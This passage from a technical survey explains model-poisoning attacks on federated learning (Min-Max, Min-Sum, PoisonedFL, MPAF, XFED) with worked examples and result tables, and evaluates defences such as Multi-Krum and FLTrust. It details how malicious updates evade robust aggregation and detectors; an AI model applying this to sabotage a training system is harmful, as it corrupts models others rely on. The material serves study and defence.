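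- Against Multi-Krum, γ passes if the rule selects every malicious update, which leaves the fewest places for honest ones. The attack on Bulyan works in the same way, because Bulyan's first step selects updates similarly.
- Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker looks for the γ that moves the server's result furthest from the honest mean.

In every case the malicious clients send identical updates. The search can miss the best value against Krum because the acceptable values may have gaps between them, as in the nine-client example.

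### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed two attacks for a server that keeps its rule secret. Min-Max takes the largest γ for which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

max over i of ‖m − gᵢ‖ ≤ max over i, j of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖,

where gᵢ is the gradient of honest client i. Min-Sum adds up squared distances instead. The malicious update's total squared distance to all the honest updates may not exceed the largest such total for any honest update:

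Σᵢ ‖m − gᵢ‖² ≤ max over i of Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖².

Both conditions hold at γ = 0, and if they hold at some γ, they also hold at every smaller one. The valid values of γ therefore have no gaps, so the search is reliable once it starts in the right range.

The six honest updates are again −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.3. The two furthest apart differ by 1.9. An attacker who pushes downwards sends 0.3 − γ, which is furthest from 1.3, at a distance of 1 + γ. Min-Max limits this distance to 1.9, so γ can be at most 0.9, and the three malicious clients all send −0.6, the same as the lowest honest update. This works against several rules. Krum outputs −0.6, Multi-Krum averaging six updates about −0.42, the trimmed mean −0.23 and the median −0.2. The plain average is 0.

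Min-Sum requires only that the malicious update lie no further from the honest mean than the most distant honest update does, because the total squared distance from any point to a set of updates equals a fixed amount plus the number of updates times the point's squared distance from their mean. In the example, the most distant honest update is 1.3, at a distance of 1 from the mean, so γ = 1 and the malicious clients send −0.7, slightly outside the honest range.

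Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that Min-Sum has a stricter constraint than Min-Max and keeps its updates closer to the honest mean, but the example shows that this isn't always true. It is true when the honest updates form two opposed groups. Suppose each group lies at distance 1 from the mean and the attacker pushes at right angles to the line between them. Min-Max then allows γ = √3, or about 1.73, while Min-Sum allows only γ = 1.

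### Measured damage

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks with 20% of clients malicious. They measured each run by its best global model from any round, so the attacker had to prevent a good model in every round. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points on IID data, for attackers who couldn't see honest clients' updates. Only the attacker in the last column knew the aggregation rule.

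| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy without attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| | Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| | Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| | Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 45.0 |
| | Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
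| MNIST | Krum | 88.6% | 9.4 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| | Multi-Krum | 96.1% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| | Bulyan | 95.4% | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| | Trimmed mean | 96.2% | 5.1 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| | Median | 93.2% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Keeping the rule secret gave the server little protection. In nine of the ten rows, the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum did at least 80% as much damage as the tailored attack. The exception was Krum on CIFAR-10, where the tailored attack cut accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. In three rows, an attack that didn't use the rule did more damage than the tailored one. The gaps on MNIST and under the median are small enough to be due to chance, because each figure averages only three runs. Bulyan's gap of 6.5 points suggests that getting every malicious update selected isn't the best objective against it.

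Min-Sum did more harm than Min-Max under Krum, but Min-Max did more under the trimmed mean. The paper attributes this to Min-Sum's updates lying closer to the honest mean, which makes Krum more likely to select them, and to Min-Max's larger shifts, which do more harm under rules that combine many updates. This explanation fits the results. It also implies that real honest updates differ in a few shared directions, as in the example with two opposed groups, because independent noise would give the two attacks almost the same limit on their shifts.

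FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, is naturally non-IID. On it, Min-Max lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 79.5 points, from 86.6%, but Krum's by only 1.1 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that when clients' data differ greatly, the malicious update can end up so far from the honest ones that Krum easily rejects it. When they artificially skewed the MNIST and Purchase data, every attack had more impact as the skew increased.

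Client sampling weakened the attacks. When the server used ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round, the impact of the tailored attack with full knowledge fell by 9.6 points under Krum, 14.6 under Multi-Krum and 31.8 under the trimmed mean. Many rounds then included few malicious clients, so the model had time to recover.

### How much noise hiding requires

An attacker who stays within the honest spread can reverse training only if that spread is wide enough. When the six honest updates are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, an attacker using Min-Max sends 0.6, which still points in the correct direction.

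Suppose each honest update to a large model equals the honest mean plus noise of length r, and that different clients' noise vectors are at right angles to one another and to the mean, as independent noise over many parameters nearly is. Two honest updates then lie r√2 apart. A malicious update shifted by γ directly against the mean lies √(γ² + r²) from each honest one. Min-Max requires this distance to be at most r√2, so it allows γ up to r. Min-Sum has the same limit because every honest update lies at distance r from the mean.

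If a share α of the clients is malicious and the server takes a plain average, the combined update has length G − αr along the honest direction. It reverses only if

αr > G.

With 20% of clients malicious, the noise must be more than five times as long as the signal for the attacker to reverse the model's step. If the noise is only twice as long, the attacker shortens each step by 40%.

The table extends this estimate to the robust rules for 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. It assumes that the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every parameter, that the honest change is also the same size in every parameter, and that Multi-Krum and Bulyan select every malicious update.

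| Rule | Backward shift | Ratio r/G above which the step reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20r | 5.0 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 80 updates | 0.25r | 4.0 |
| Trimmed mean, cutting 20 from each end | 0.31r | 3.2 |
| Median | 0.32r | 3.1 |
| Bulyan | 0.86r | 1.2 |
| Krum | 1.00r | 1.0 |

Plain averaging resists this attack best, even though a single distant update can ruin it. Every robust rule in the table gives the hidden updates more influence than their 20% share, and Krum gives them all the influence. From most to least resistant, the rules rank as averaging, the trimmed mean, Bulyan and Krum, the same order as in the experiments with *A Little Is Enough*.

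Since r/G usually rises as training converges, a hidden attack may only slow training at first and become able to reverse it later.

The thresholds don't apply to the inverse standard deviation vector, which does harm without reversing each step, but the same calculation shows how far an attacker can push along it. With independent noise, the vector σ has length r, so Min-Max allows γ of about 1. In the CIFAR-10 tests, with ten malicious clients among 50, the formula from *A Little Is Enough* would give z of 0.47 or 0.25. Both attacks shift gradients along σ on this dataset, so Min-Max can push two to four times as far. This supports Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's explanation that the older attack did less damage because its shifts were small.

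### The effect of longer local training

These experiments and the estimate above concern clients that send one gradient per round, but in many federated systems clients take several steps before reporting. If each client takes E steps and the model changes little in the meantime, the signal grows by a factor of E. Noise from randomly chosen batches partly cancels from step to step and grows only by a factor of √E, so r/G falls by a factor of √E. Taking 25 steps would lower r/G from 5 to 1, which is too low for Min-Max to reverse the step under any rule in the table.

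Min-Max should therefore look weak in tests with many local steps and similar client data. Fang and colleagues' attack on the median weakened in the same way.

The benefit is limited because batch noise is only one source of the honest spread. Clients with different data also pull the model in different directions at every step, and these differences grow by a factor of E, as the signal does. The ratio of spread to signal therefore levels off after some number of steps, at a value that depends on how much the clients' data differ. If the data are strongly skewed, that value may still be high enough for an attacker to reverse training.

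## Attacks that work over many rounds or without coordination

In each round, the attacks described so far work out afresh which way the honest updates point and push the model the opposite way as far as the aggregation rule allows. But the honest direction changes over the hundreds or thousands of rounds that training takes, so one round's push may undo the previous one.

### Why repeated reversals cancel

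*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* measured how often this happens. For each malicious update, it calculated the share of parameters whose change had the opposite sign from the round before. The test ran Fang and colleagues' attack with full knowledge against the trimmed mean on MNIST, with one fake client for every five genuine ones. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs flipped each round and the model's error stayed high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% flipped, close to the 50% expected if the signs were random. Training recovered, and the final model was accurate.

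Suppose an attack shifts a parameter by one unit every round, and the sign of the shift has a fixed chance of flipping from one round to the next, independently of earlier flips. If the sign never flips, the parameter moves 1,000 units in 1,000 rounds. With a 10% chance of flipping, the parameter typically ends up about 95 units from where it started, and with a 40% chance, about 39.

Signs flip more often late in training because the honest direction is then mostly noise. In the earlier model with one parameter x and loss x²/2, the attacker can shift the combined gradient by up to 0.5. If each round's honest gradient is x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, then at x = 0.5 it is negative in about 31% of rounds. An attacker who opposes the gradient it sees therefore pushes the model away from the best value, 0, in 69% of rounds and towards it in the rest, for an average push away of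 about 0.19. The honest gradient pulls the model towards 0 with an average strength of 0.5, so the model moves back towards 0 on average. This pull also exceeds the average push at every other nonzero x, so training settles around 0 despite the attack.

A constant push of the same size holds the model at about 0.5, as in the earlier example. Pushing in a fixed direction can therefore do more damage than pushing exactly against each round's honest update, because much of the push against each update only counteracts noise.

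### Fake clients and a fixed target

An attacker who doesn't need to see honest updates doesn't need to compromise genuine clients either. It can register fake ones, for instance by running emulated Android phones on a laptop. MPAF, published by Cao and Gong in 2022, works this way. The attacker picks a random model w′, and in every round each fake client sends

λ(w′ − w),

where w is the current global model and λ is a large number, usually a million. The attacker only has to know w, which the server sends to its clients anyway.

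MPAF pulls the model towards the same target throughout, yet more than 35% of the signs in its updates flipped in every round of the MNIST test. This is probably because the pull on a parameter reverses once the parameter passes its value in the random model w′. The attack then holds parameters near w′ instead of driving them further away. Its updates are also so large that a rule comparing whole updates can easily reject them.

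### How PoisonedFL works

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (CVPR 2025) presented PoisonedFL, which pushes the model in a fixed direction instead of toward a fixed target. The attacker also uses fake clients and knows only the global models that the server sends out, not the defence or any genuine client's data or updates.

Before the attack begins, the attacker draws a random sign vector s, with +1 or −1 for each parameter, and keeps it for the whole of training. In round t, every fake client sends the update

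cᵗ × ‖gᵗ⁻¹‖ × vᵗ ⊙ s,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attacker calculates the other parts as follows:

1. It subtracts the last two global models to find gᵗ⁻¹, the server's combined update in the previous round. The length of that update, ‖gᵗ⁻¹‖, shows how large a change the server is currently accepting.
2. It estimates what the genuine clients contributed. To do this, it rescales its own previous update to the length of gᵗ⁻¹ and subtracts it from gᵗ⁻¹. It then takes absolute values and scales the result to length 1. This gives vᵗ, which sets the relative sizes of the changes to different parameters.
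3. It chooses the factor cᵗ, which starts at 8, by testing whether the attack has been working over the past 50 rounds. If the test finds no sign of success, the attacker multiplies the factor by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

Suppose a model has two parameters and s is (+1, −1). In the last round, the fake clients sent (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1, and the global model moved by (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The attacker rescales its own update to (0.4, −0.3) and subtracts it from the global model's movement, which leaves (−0.1, 0.7). The absolute values, scaled to length 1, are about (0.14, 0.99). With a factor of 8, each fake client now sends about (0.57, −3.96). The new push is mostly on the second parameter, which had moved against the attacker's chosen direction.

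To test whether the attack is working, the attacker counts how many parameters moved in the direction given by s over the 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, each parameter would match its random sign with probability one half. The attacker concludes that the attack is working if chance alone would produce at least that many matches no more than 1% of the time. For the network with 199,210 parameters mentioned earlier, a match rate of about 50.3% is enough. The test can therefore detect a very weak influence, but passing it doesn't mean that the model has become inaccurate.

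Tying the length to the previous global update also creates feedback. In the main experiments, the attacker added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so a sixth of all clients were malicious. Under plain averaging with a factor of 8, the malicious part of each new step is about 1.33 times as long as the previous step. The steps therefore tend to grow from round to round until the model is useless.

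### What PoisonedFL achieved

The experiments used five datasets. A tenth of the clients took part in each round, and training lasted thousands of rounds (6,000 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10). The table gives test error rates, in percent, from the 2024 version of *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Norm bounding shortens long updates to a set length before averaging. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes on a root dataset, and FLAME filters out clients whose models point in unusual directions.

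| Dataset | Defence | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain average | 34.2 | 72.1 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| | Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 34.8 | 90.0 |
| | Median | 34.5 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| | Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| | Norm bounding | 35.0 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| | FLTrust | 34.8 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 88.8 |
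| | FLAME | 37.5 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 80.1 |
| Purchase | Plain average | 8.7 | 97.0 | 34.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| | Multi-Krum | 11.1 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| | Median | 16.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 37.3 | 70.5 |
| | Trimmed mean | 8.4 | 70.0 | 20.8 | 35.1 | 53.9 |
| | Norm bounding | 8.3 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
| | FLTrust | 21.5 | 56.1 | 65.2 | 23.5 | 67.3 |
| | FLAME | 12.3 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 28.1 |

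Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL reduced the model to random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method. It used less information than Fang and colleagues' attack and Min-Max, which were given every genuine client's update. When those two attacks instead used training data reconstructed from past global models, they usually did less harm. With median aggregation on MNIST, for example, Fang and colleagues' attack then left the error rate at 4.7%, the same as with no attack.

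PoisonedFL can succeed even when a filter removes most of its malicious updates. On Purchase, about 32% of them got through Multi-Krum. A typical round included 24 fake clients and 120 genuine ones, and Multi-Krum averaged 120 of their updates, so only about eight of the averaged updates were malicious. Because the malicious updates pushed in the same direction in every round, a share of about 6.5% was enough to raise the error rate from 11% to 74%.

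A variant that scaled the update by a fixed factor of 100,000 did about as much damage as one with a carefully chosen length against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding. This is because extreme values still shift the median and the trimmed mean, and norm bounding shortens an update without changing its direction. It did much less damage against Multi-Krum, which can discard the whole update.

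PoisonedFL also worked in settings where attacks that hide within the spread of honest updates are weak. On CIFAR-10, it reduced models to near-random guessing even with IID data, and with anywhere from one to ten passes over the local data per round. With only 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, it broke every defence tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The choice of sign vector mattered little, as the error under FLTrust was between 88% and 90% across six random draws on CIFAR-10.

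A random direction can ruin a model because few of the possible combinations of parameters make an accurate one. The paper showed this by moving an accurate Purchase model steadily further in a random direction until its predictions were close to guesses. On Purchase, PoisonedFL moved the trimmed-mean model about 657 units from where it started, compared with 61 under Fang and colleagues' attack.

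Distance doesn't fully explain the damage, however. In that same case, Fang and colleagues' attack moved the model less than a tenth as far but produced a higher error rate, 70.0% compared with 53.9%. A well-chosen direction can do more damage than a random one if the attacker can keep to it. The advantage of a random direction is that the attacker can keep to it without knowing anything about honest training.

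A server could also look for the constant direction itself. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* tested a detector that counts how many signs each client flips between rounds and removes the group with the fewest flips. The detector caught the original attack, but the attacker evaded it by flipping a random 8% or so of the signs in each round and making those changes tiny. This modified attack left the model close to random guessing. A second detector looked for near-identical updates, and the attacker defeated it by adding enough noise to make the fake clients' updates differ. These tests covered only CIFAR-10 with the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding.

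### XFED: attackers who never communicate

PoisonedFL's fake clients all send the same update, which is easy to arrange when they run on one attacker's machines. Real phones infected with malware would be harder to coordinate, since regular contact with a control server might expose them. In April 2026, Mouri and colleagues introduced XFED for this case. Each malicious client runs the same code but doesn't communicate with the others while preparing its updates. It needs only its own data and the global models it has received, and doesn't know the aggregation rule.

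The client first trains honestly to obtain φ. It then sends

φ + μψ,

where ψ is a perturbation vector of length 1 and μ sets the size of the shift. The stronger version of the attack uses the inverse unit vector, ψ = −φ/‖φ‖. A weaker version uses the inverse signs of φ. The inverse standard deviation isn't available, because a client working alone sees only one update.

To choose μ, the client records the most recent changes between successive global models (eight by default). For each parameter, it calculates the median change and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the changes from their median. A few extreme rounds have little effect on either measure. The client then adds λ times the MAD to the median for each parameter, and μ is the length of the resulting vector.

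Suppose a model has one parameter and its last eight changes were −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The median is 0.15 and the MAD is 0.2. With λ = 4, the value used in the main experiments, μ is 0.15 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.95. If all eight changes had the opposite signs, they would be just as large, but the median would be −0.15 and μ would be only 0.65.

The value of λ comes from a common outlier test, which for normally distributed data rejects values more than about 5.19 MADs from the median. The attack worked about equally well with λ between 3 and 7, but extreme values weakened it. On MNIST under plain averaging, its impact was 24.6 points with λ = 0, 81.4 with λ = 4 and 10.0 with λ = 100.

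Mouri and colleagues argue that changes in the global model are a reasonable guide to how far apart honest clients' models are. This estimate is rough because averaging removes much of the noise in individual updates. If 100 clients' noise is independent, the noise in their average is a tenth as large as one client's.

The method also assumes that a client receives the global model in every round, even when the server hasn't chosen it to take part. If the server picks 1% of clients each round and sends the model only to them, a client receives it about once in 100 rounds, and the difference between two models it receives may cover 100 rounds of training. PoisonedFL's attacker avoids this problem by pooling the models its fake clients receive.

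### XFED's results by defence

In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious. The table gives the attack impact of the stronger version, based on average accuracy over the last tenth of training. The tests on the first four datasets used 30 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. HAR contains movement data from the smartphones of 30 people, each treated as one client. The last column gives results from a simulation of 50,000 clients, 500 of which took part in each round, on the handwritten characters of EMNIST.

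| Defence | Purchase | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | HAR | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.5 | 81.4 | 76.5 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Median | 36.3 | 12.2 | 26.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 43.4 | 15.2 | 51.2 | 15.5 | 21.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 17.5 | 12.5 | 21.9 | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| Clipped clustering | 68.9 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| SignGuard | 68.0 | 81.2 | 28.4 | 44.4 | 64.5 |
| FLAME | 52.9 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 56.2 | 68.0 |
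| FreqFed | 68.3 | 80.9 | 29.9 | 51.3 | 66.3 |
| FoolsGold | 56.0 | 36.1 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Multi-Krum, one of the oldest defences in the table, resisted XFED much better than most of the newer ones. On MNIST, XFED did almost as much damage under clipped clustering, SignGuard, FLAME and FreqFed as under plain averaging, but its impact under Multi-Krum was only 12.5 points. FLTrust kept the impact below nine points on every dataset.

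Multi-Krum's advantage fits the earlier analysis of Krum, which favours low-noise updates that have near-copies. An XFED client's update has no near-copies and keeps much of its own noise. If the shift leaves that noise unchanged, the squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is about 2V + μ², compared with 2V between two honest updates, so malicious updates tend to score slightly worse.

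This protection has limits. In a further test on Purchase, with 100 of 10,000 clients selected per round, XFED's impact under Multi-Krum was 40.2 points, and MPAF and PoisonedFL did slightly more damage. Random selection may have contributed, since some rounds then include more malicious clients than Multi-Krum allows for. Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum when the server has no root dataset and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

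The attack generally grew stronger as the share of malicious clients rose from 1% to 30%. On MNIST, 5% was enough to break clipped clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold, FLAME and FreqFed, while the other attacks needed about 20%. On Purchase with 10,000 clients, the impact under SignGuard rose from 22.5 points with 5% of clients malicious to 73.2 with 20%. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, did poorly with few attackers, better with more, and worse again at the highest shares.

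### What XFED actually reverses

Mouri and colleagues describe XFED as pushing the model backwards, but their definitions leave some doubt about what the attack reverses. They call φ an update but define it as the client's whole local model after training, and reversing the update is a different attack from reversing the whole model.

If φ is the client's change to the model, the formula with the inverse unit vector multiplies that change by 1 − μ/‖φ‖. With 20% of clients malicious and honest updates that largely agree, this reverses a plain average only if the multiplier is below −4, which means μ must be more than five times the length of an honest update. A value based on recent global changes is unlikely to be that large with λ = 4, so it is hard to see how this version could cut MNIST accuracy by 81 points.

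If φ is the whole model, as the definition states, the attack shrinks all the client's parameters towards zero by the same proportion. The direction of this change barely varies between rounds, so the effect accumulates, as in PoisonedFL. The shrinking would also explain why FLAME fails, because FLAME compares the directions of clients' whole models, and shrinking a model doesn't change its direction. The inverse sign vector does change the direction, and its impact on MNIST under FLAME was only 3.4 points, compared with 79.2 for the inverse unit vector, which supports this explanation.

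The second reading fits the results better, though the paper's open-source code would be more reliable evidence. If that reading is correct, XFED shows that independent clients can succeed by agreeing in advance on a direction that each can work out for itself, rather than by reversing honest training.

### Two papers, two verdicts on PoisonedFL

PoisonedFL did far less damage in Mouri and colleagues' experiments than in its own paper. On MNIST, its impact was 4.7 points under Multi-Krum, 7.2 under FLTrust and 3.6 under FLAME. In the original tests, it raised the error rate under each of these defences by more than 70 points.

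Mouri and colleagues say that PoisonedFL is sensitive to its parameters and doesn't carry over well to small federations of organisations. Shorter training may also have weakened the attack in their tests, because small pushes in a fixed direction need time to add up. They trained on MNIST for 275 rounds, compared with 6,000 in the original experiments. Their clients also had IID data, whereas clients in the original MNIST experiments had skewed data. Each paper found its own attack the strongest overall, so the ranking remains uncertain until someone compares the two under the same conditions.

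### Steering to a chosen accuracy

An attacker may want to make a model slightly worse rather than useless, because a competitor is less likely to notice a small drop in accuracy. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) introduced a flexible model poisoning attack (FMPA) that lets the attacker choose how far accuracy falls. The attacker predicts the next global model from past ones, then fine-tunes the predicted model until its accuracy falls to the desired level, while keeping the changes to its parameters small. The attacker uses the result to prepare the malicious updates. This requires past global models and some data for the fine-tuning, but no knowledge of the aggregation rule or honest updates.

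Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar goal in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. Their attack, FedSA, can aim to reduce the global model's accuracy by a set amount, such as 10%. It uses sliding mode control, an engineering method for steering a system to a chosen state and holding it there despite disturbances. The controller repeatedly measures how far the system is from that state and pushes it back from either side. To do this in federated learning, where honest training is the disturbance, the attacker has to observe the global model repeatedly and be able to tell how far it is from the target.

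Changing direction can be useful in these attacks. If the model becomes less accurate than the attacker intended, the attacker has to let it improve or even help it improve.

### Learning an attack policy

An attacker can have a program learn by trial and error how to craft malicious updates, instead of writing a formula for them. *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward over time.

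The attacker first uses the global models it receives to estimate what the clients' combined data look like. It then simulates a federation with similar data and trains an attack policy there. The policy takes the current state of training as input and outputs the malicious clients' next updates. Its reward increases with the damage to the simulated model. Once the policy is trained, the attacker uses it to choose the malicious updates in the real federation.

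The reward covers many rounds, so the policy can do less damage now to do more later. Fang and colleagues' attack doesn't do this, because it maximises the directed deviation in each round separately.

An attacker needs more knowledge to learn a policy than to use PoisonedFL or XFED. To simulate the server, the attacker has to know or guess the aggregation rule and have a reasonable idea of how many clients take part and how they train. Errors in the estimated data also weaken the policy, and Li, Sun and Zheng derive an upper limit on how much performance the attacker loses to these errors.

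## Defences that check updates against trusted data

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean only compare clients' updates with one another, so attackers can get past them by keeping their updates within the spread of honest ones. A server with some clean data of its own can instead check whether an update improves the model on that data. An update that pushes the model against its correct direction should fail this test however close it is to the honest updates, and the test doesn't require most clients to be honest.

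### Rejecting clients by error rate or by loss

Fang and colleagues tried this idea against their own attacks, giving the server 100 validation examples. For each client, the server runs its aggregation rule once with that client's model and once without it, then tests both global models on the validation examples. It removes the f clients whose inclusion does the most harm and aggregates the rest. One version measures harm by the increase in error rate, and another by the increase in loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in each answer. A combined version removes every client that either version would remove.

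The table gives error rates for logistic regression on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and an attacker with partial knowledge. Without an attack, the error rates were 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for the trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median, and rejection did not change them.

| Server's rule | Attack designed for | No rejection | By error rate | By loss | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
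| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rejection by loss undid the attack that used values outside the honest range, returning the trimmed mean to 0.12 and the median to 0.13. Rejection by error rate did not, probably because the error rate is too coarse. With 100 examples, it changes in steps of 0.01, and leaving out one client in 100 will rarely change any prediction. The loss changes slightly whenever a client is left out, so the server can use it to rank clients.

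Neither test protected Krum, probably because both leave out one client at a time and the malicious clients can replace one another. In the nine-client example, three malicious clients sent −0.515 and Krum selected it. If the server leaves out one of them, the other two still have identical values, and Krum selects −0.515 again. It also selects −0.515 if the server leaves out any one honest client. Each client therefore appears to have no effect, and the server has no basis for rejecting the malicious ones.

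Rejection raised the error rate in nine of the table's 18 combinations of rule, attack and test. Fang and colleagues explain that this happens because the server sometimes removes honest models. They also warn that the global model will adapt more slowly to new kinds of data, because the server may mistake updates based on such data for malicious ones.

### How FLTrust combines updates

In *FLTrust* (2020), Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed comparing each update directly with one that the server computes from a root dataset, by default only 100 clean examples. Each round has four steps:

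1. The server trains a copy of the current global model on the root dataset, using the same procedure as the clients. The resulting change is the reference update, g₀.
2. For each client's update gᵢ, the server computes the cosine of its angle with the reference, cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩/(‖gᵢ‖‖g₀‖). This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The client's trust score is cᵢ if that is positive and 0 otherwise.
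3. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀, so no client gains influence by sending a long one.
4. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score, and applies the result to the global model.

Suppose the reference update is (2, 0), which has length 2, and three clients send the following updates.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
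|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (1.60, 1.20) |
| Reversed | (−4, −3) | −0.80 | 0 | (−1.60, −1.20) |
| Nearly orthogonal | (1, −10) | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.20, −1.99) |

The weighted average is about (1.45, 0.85). A plain average would be (0.33, −3.33), because the long third update would dominate it. FLTrust gives that update only 11% of the total weight.

Clipping the scores at zero is essential. Without it, the weights 0.8 and −0.8 would cancel in the denominator and the formula would give about (26, 17), a step more than 15 times as long as the reference. On non-IID MNIST, Cao and colleagues found that removing the clipping raised the error rate from 0.05 to 0.28 even without an attack, and to at least 0.90 under every attack they tested.

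Every update with a nonzero score has a positive inner product with g₀, so the weighted average does too. FLTrust therefore meets a version of Xie and colleagues' criterion in every round, with the reference update in place of the true gradient. If every score is zero, the formula divides by zero. In that case, *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which applies FLTrust to fine-tuning an image model, uses the reference update alone.

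An attacker can still push the model sideways, and the reference itself is noisy. Suppose the noise in the reference and in each honest update is three times as long as the true update, and all the noise vectors are at right angles to one another. An honest update then has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the reference. A noiseless malicious update pointing 45 degrees away from the true direction has a cosine of about 0.22, so it gets more than twice the weight of an honest update.

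Cao and colleagues proved that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound is loose for neural networks because it grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. A supporting lemma allows the combined gradient to differ from the true gradient by twice its length, which is enough to reverse it completely.

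### An adaptive attack on FLTrust

Cao and colleagues also built an attack against their own rule, FLTrust. The attack maximises Fang and colleagues' directed deviation under that rule. The attacker has full knowledge, including the reference update, and only has to choose the directions of its updates because the server rescales every update.

The attacker starts from the directions used in the attack on the trimmed mean. It adds a small random vector to one malicious client's direction and recomputes the objective. The attacker then moves the direction along the random vector if the objective rose, or the opposite way if it fell. It takes ten such steps for each malicious client and goes through the clients ten times.

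The table gives error rates with 20% of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, trimmed-mean attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Median, same adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
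| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

FLTrust's error was at most 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. It stayed similarly low on every dataset with 40% of clients malicious, and on three of them with 60%, a level that no rule relying on an honest majority could withstand.

But on all six datasets, the adaptive attack did the same damage to FLTrust, to two decimal places, as the attack it started from. The search may have been too weak to improve on its starting point. The MNIST networks have more than 100,000 parameters, and with the paper's settings each random trial vector is longer than the direction it modifies, so the trials give a poor estimate of which way to move. Cao and colleagues report choosing settings at which the attack converges, though they accept that stronger attacks may exist.

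In one variant of FLTrust, the server also included its own update in the average, with a trust score of 1. The adaptive attack raised this variant's error on non-IID MNIST to 0.94, compared with 0.06 for standard FLTrust. Cao and colleagues attribute the variant's worse results to the small root dataset, but that doesn't obviously explain so large a jump. The attack's search may just have found a better solution against the variant. If so, 0.06 is a doubtful upper limit on standard FLTrust's error under adaptive attack.

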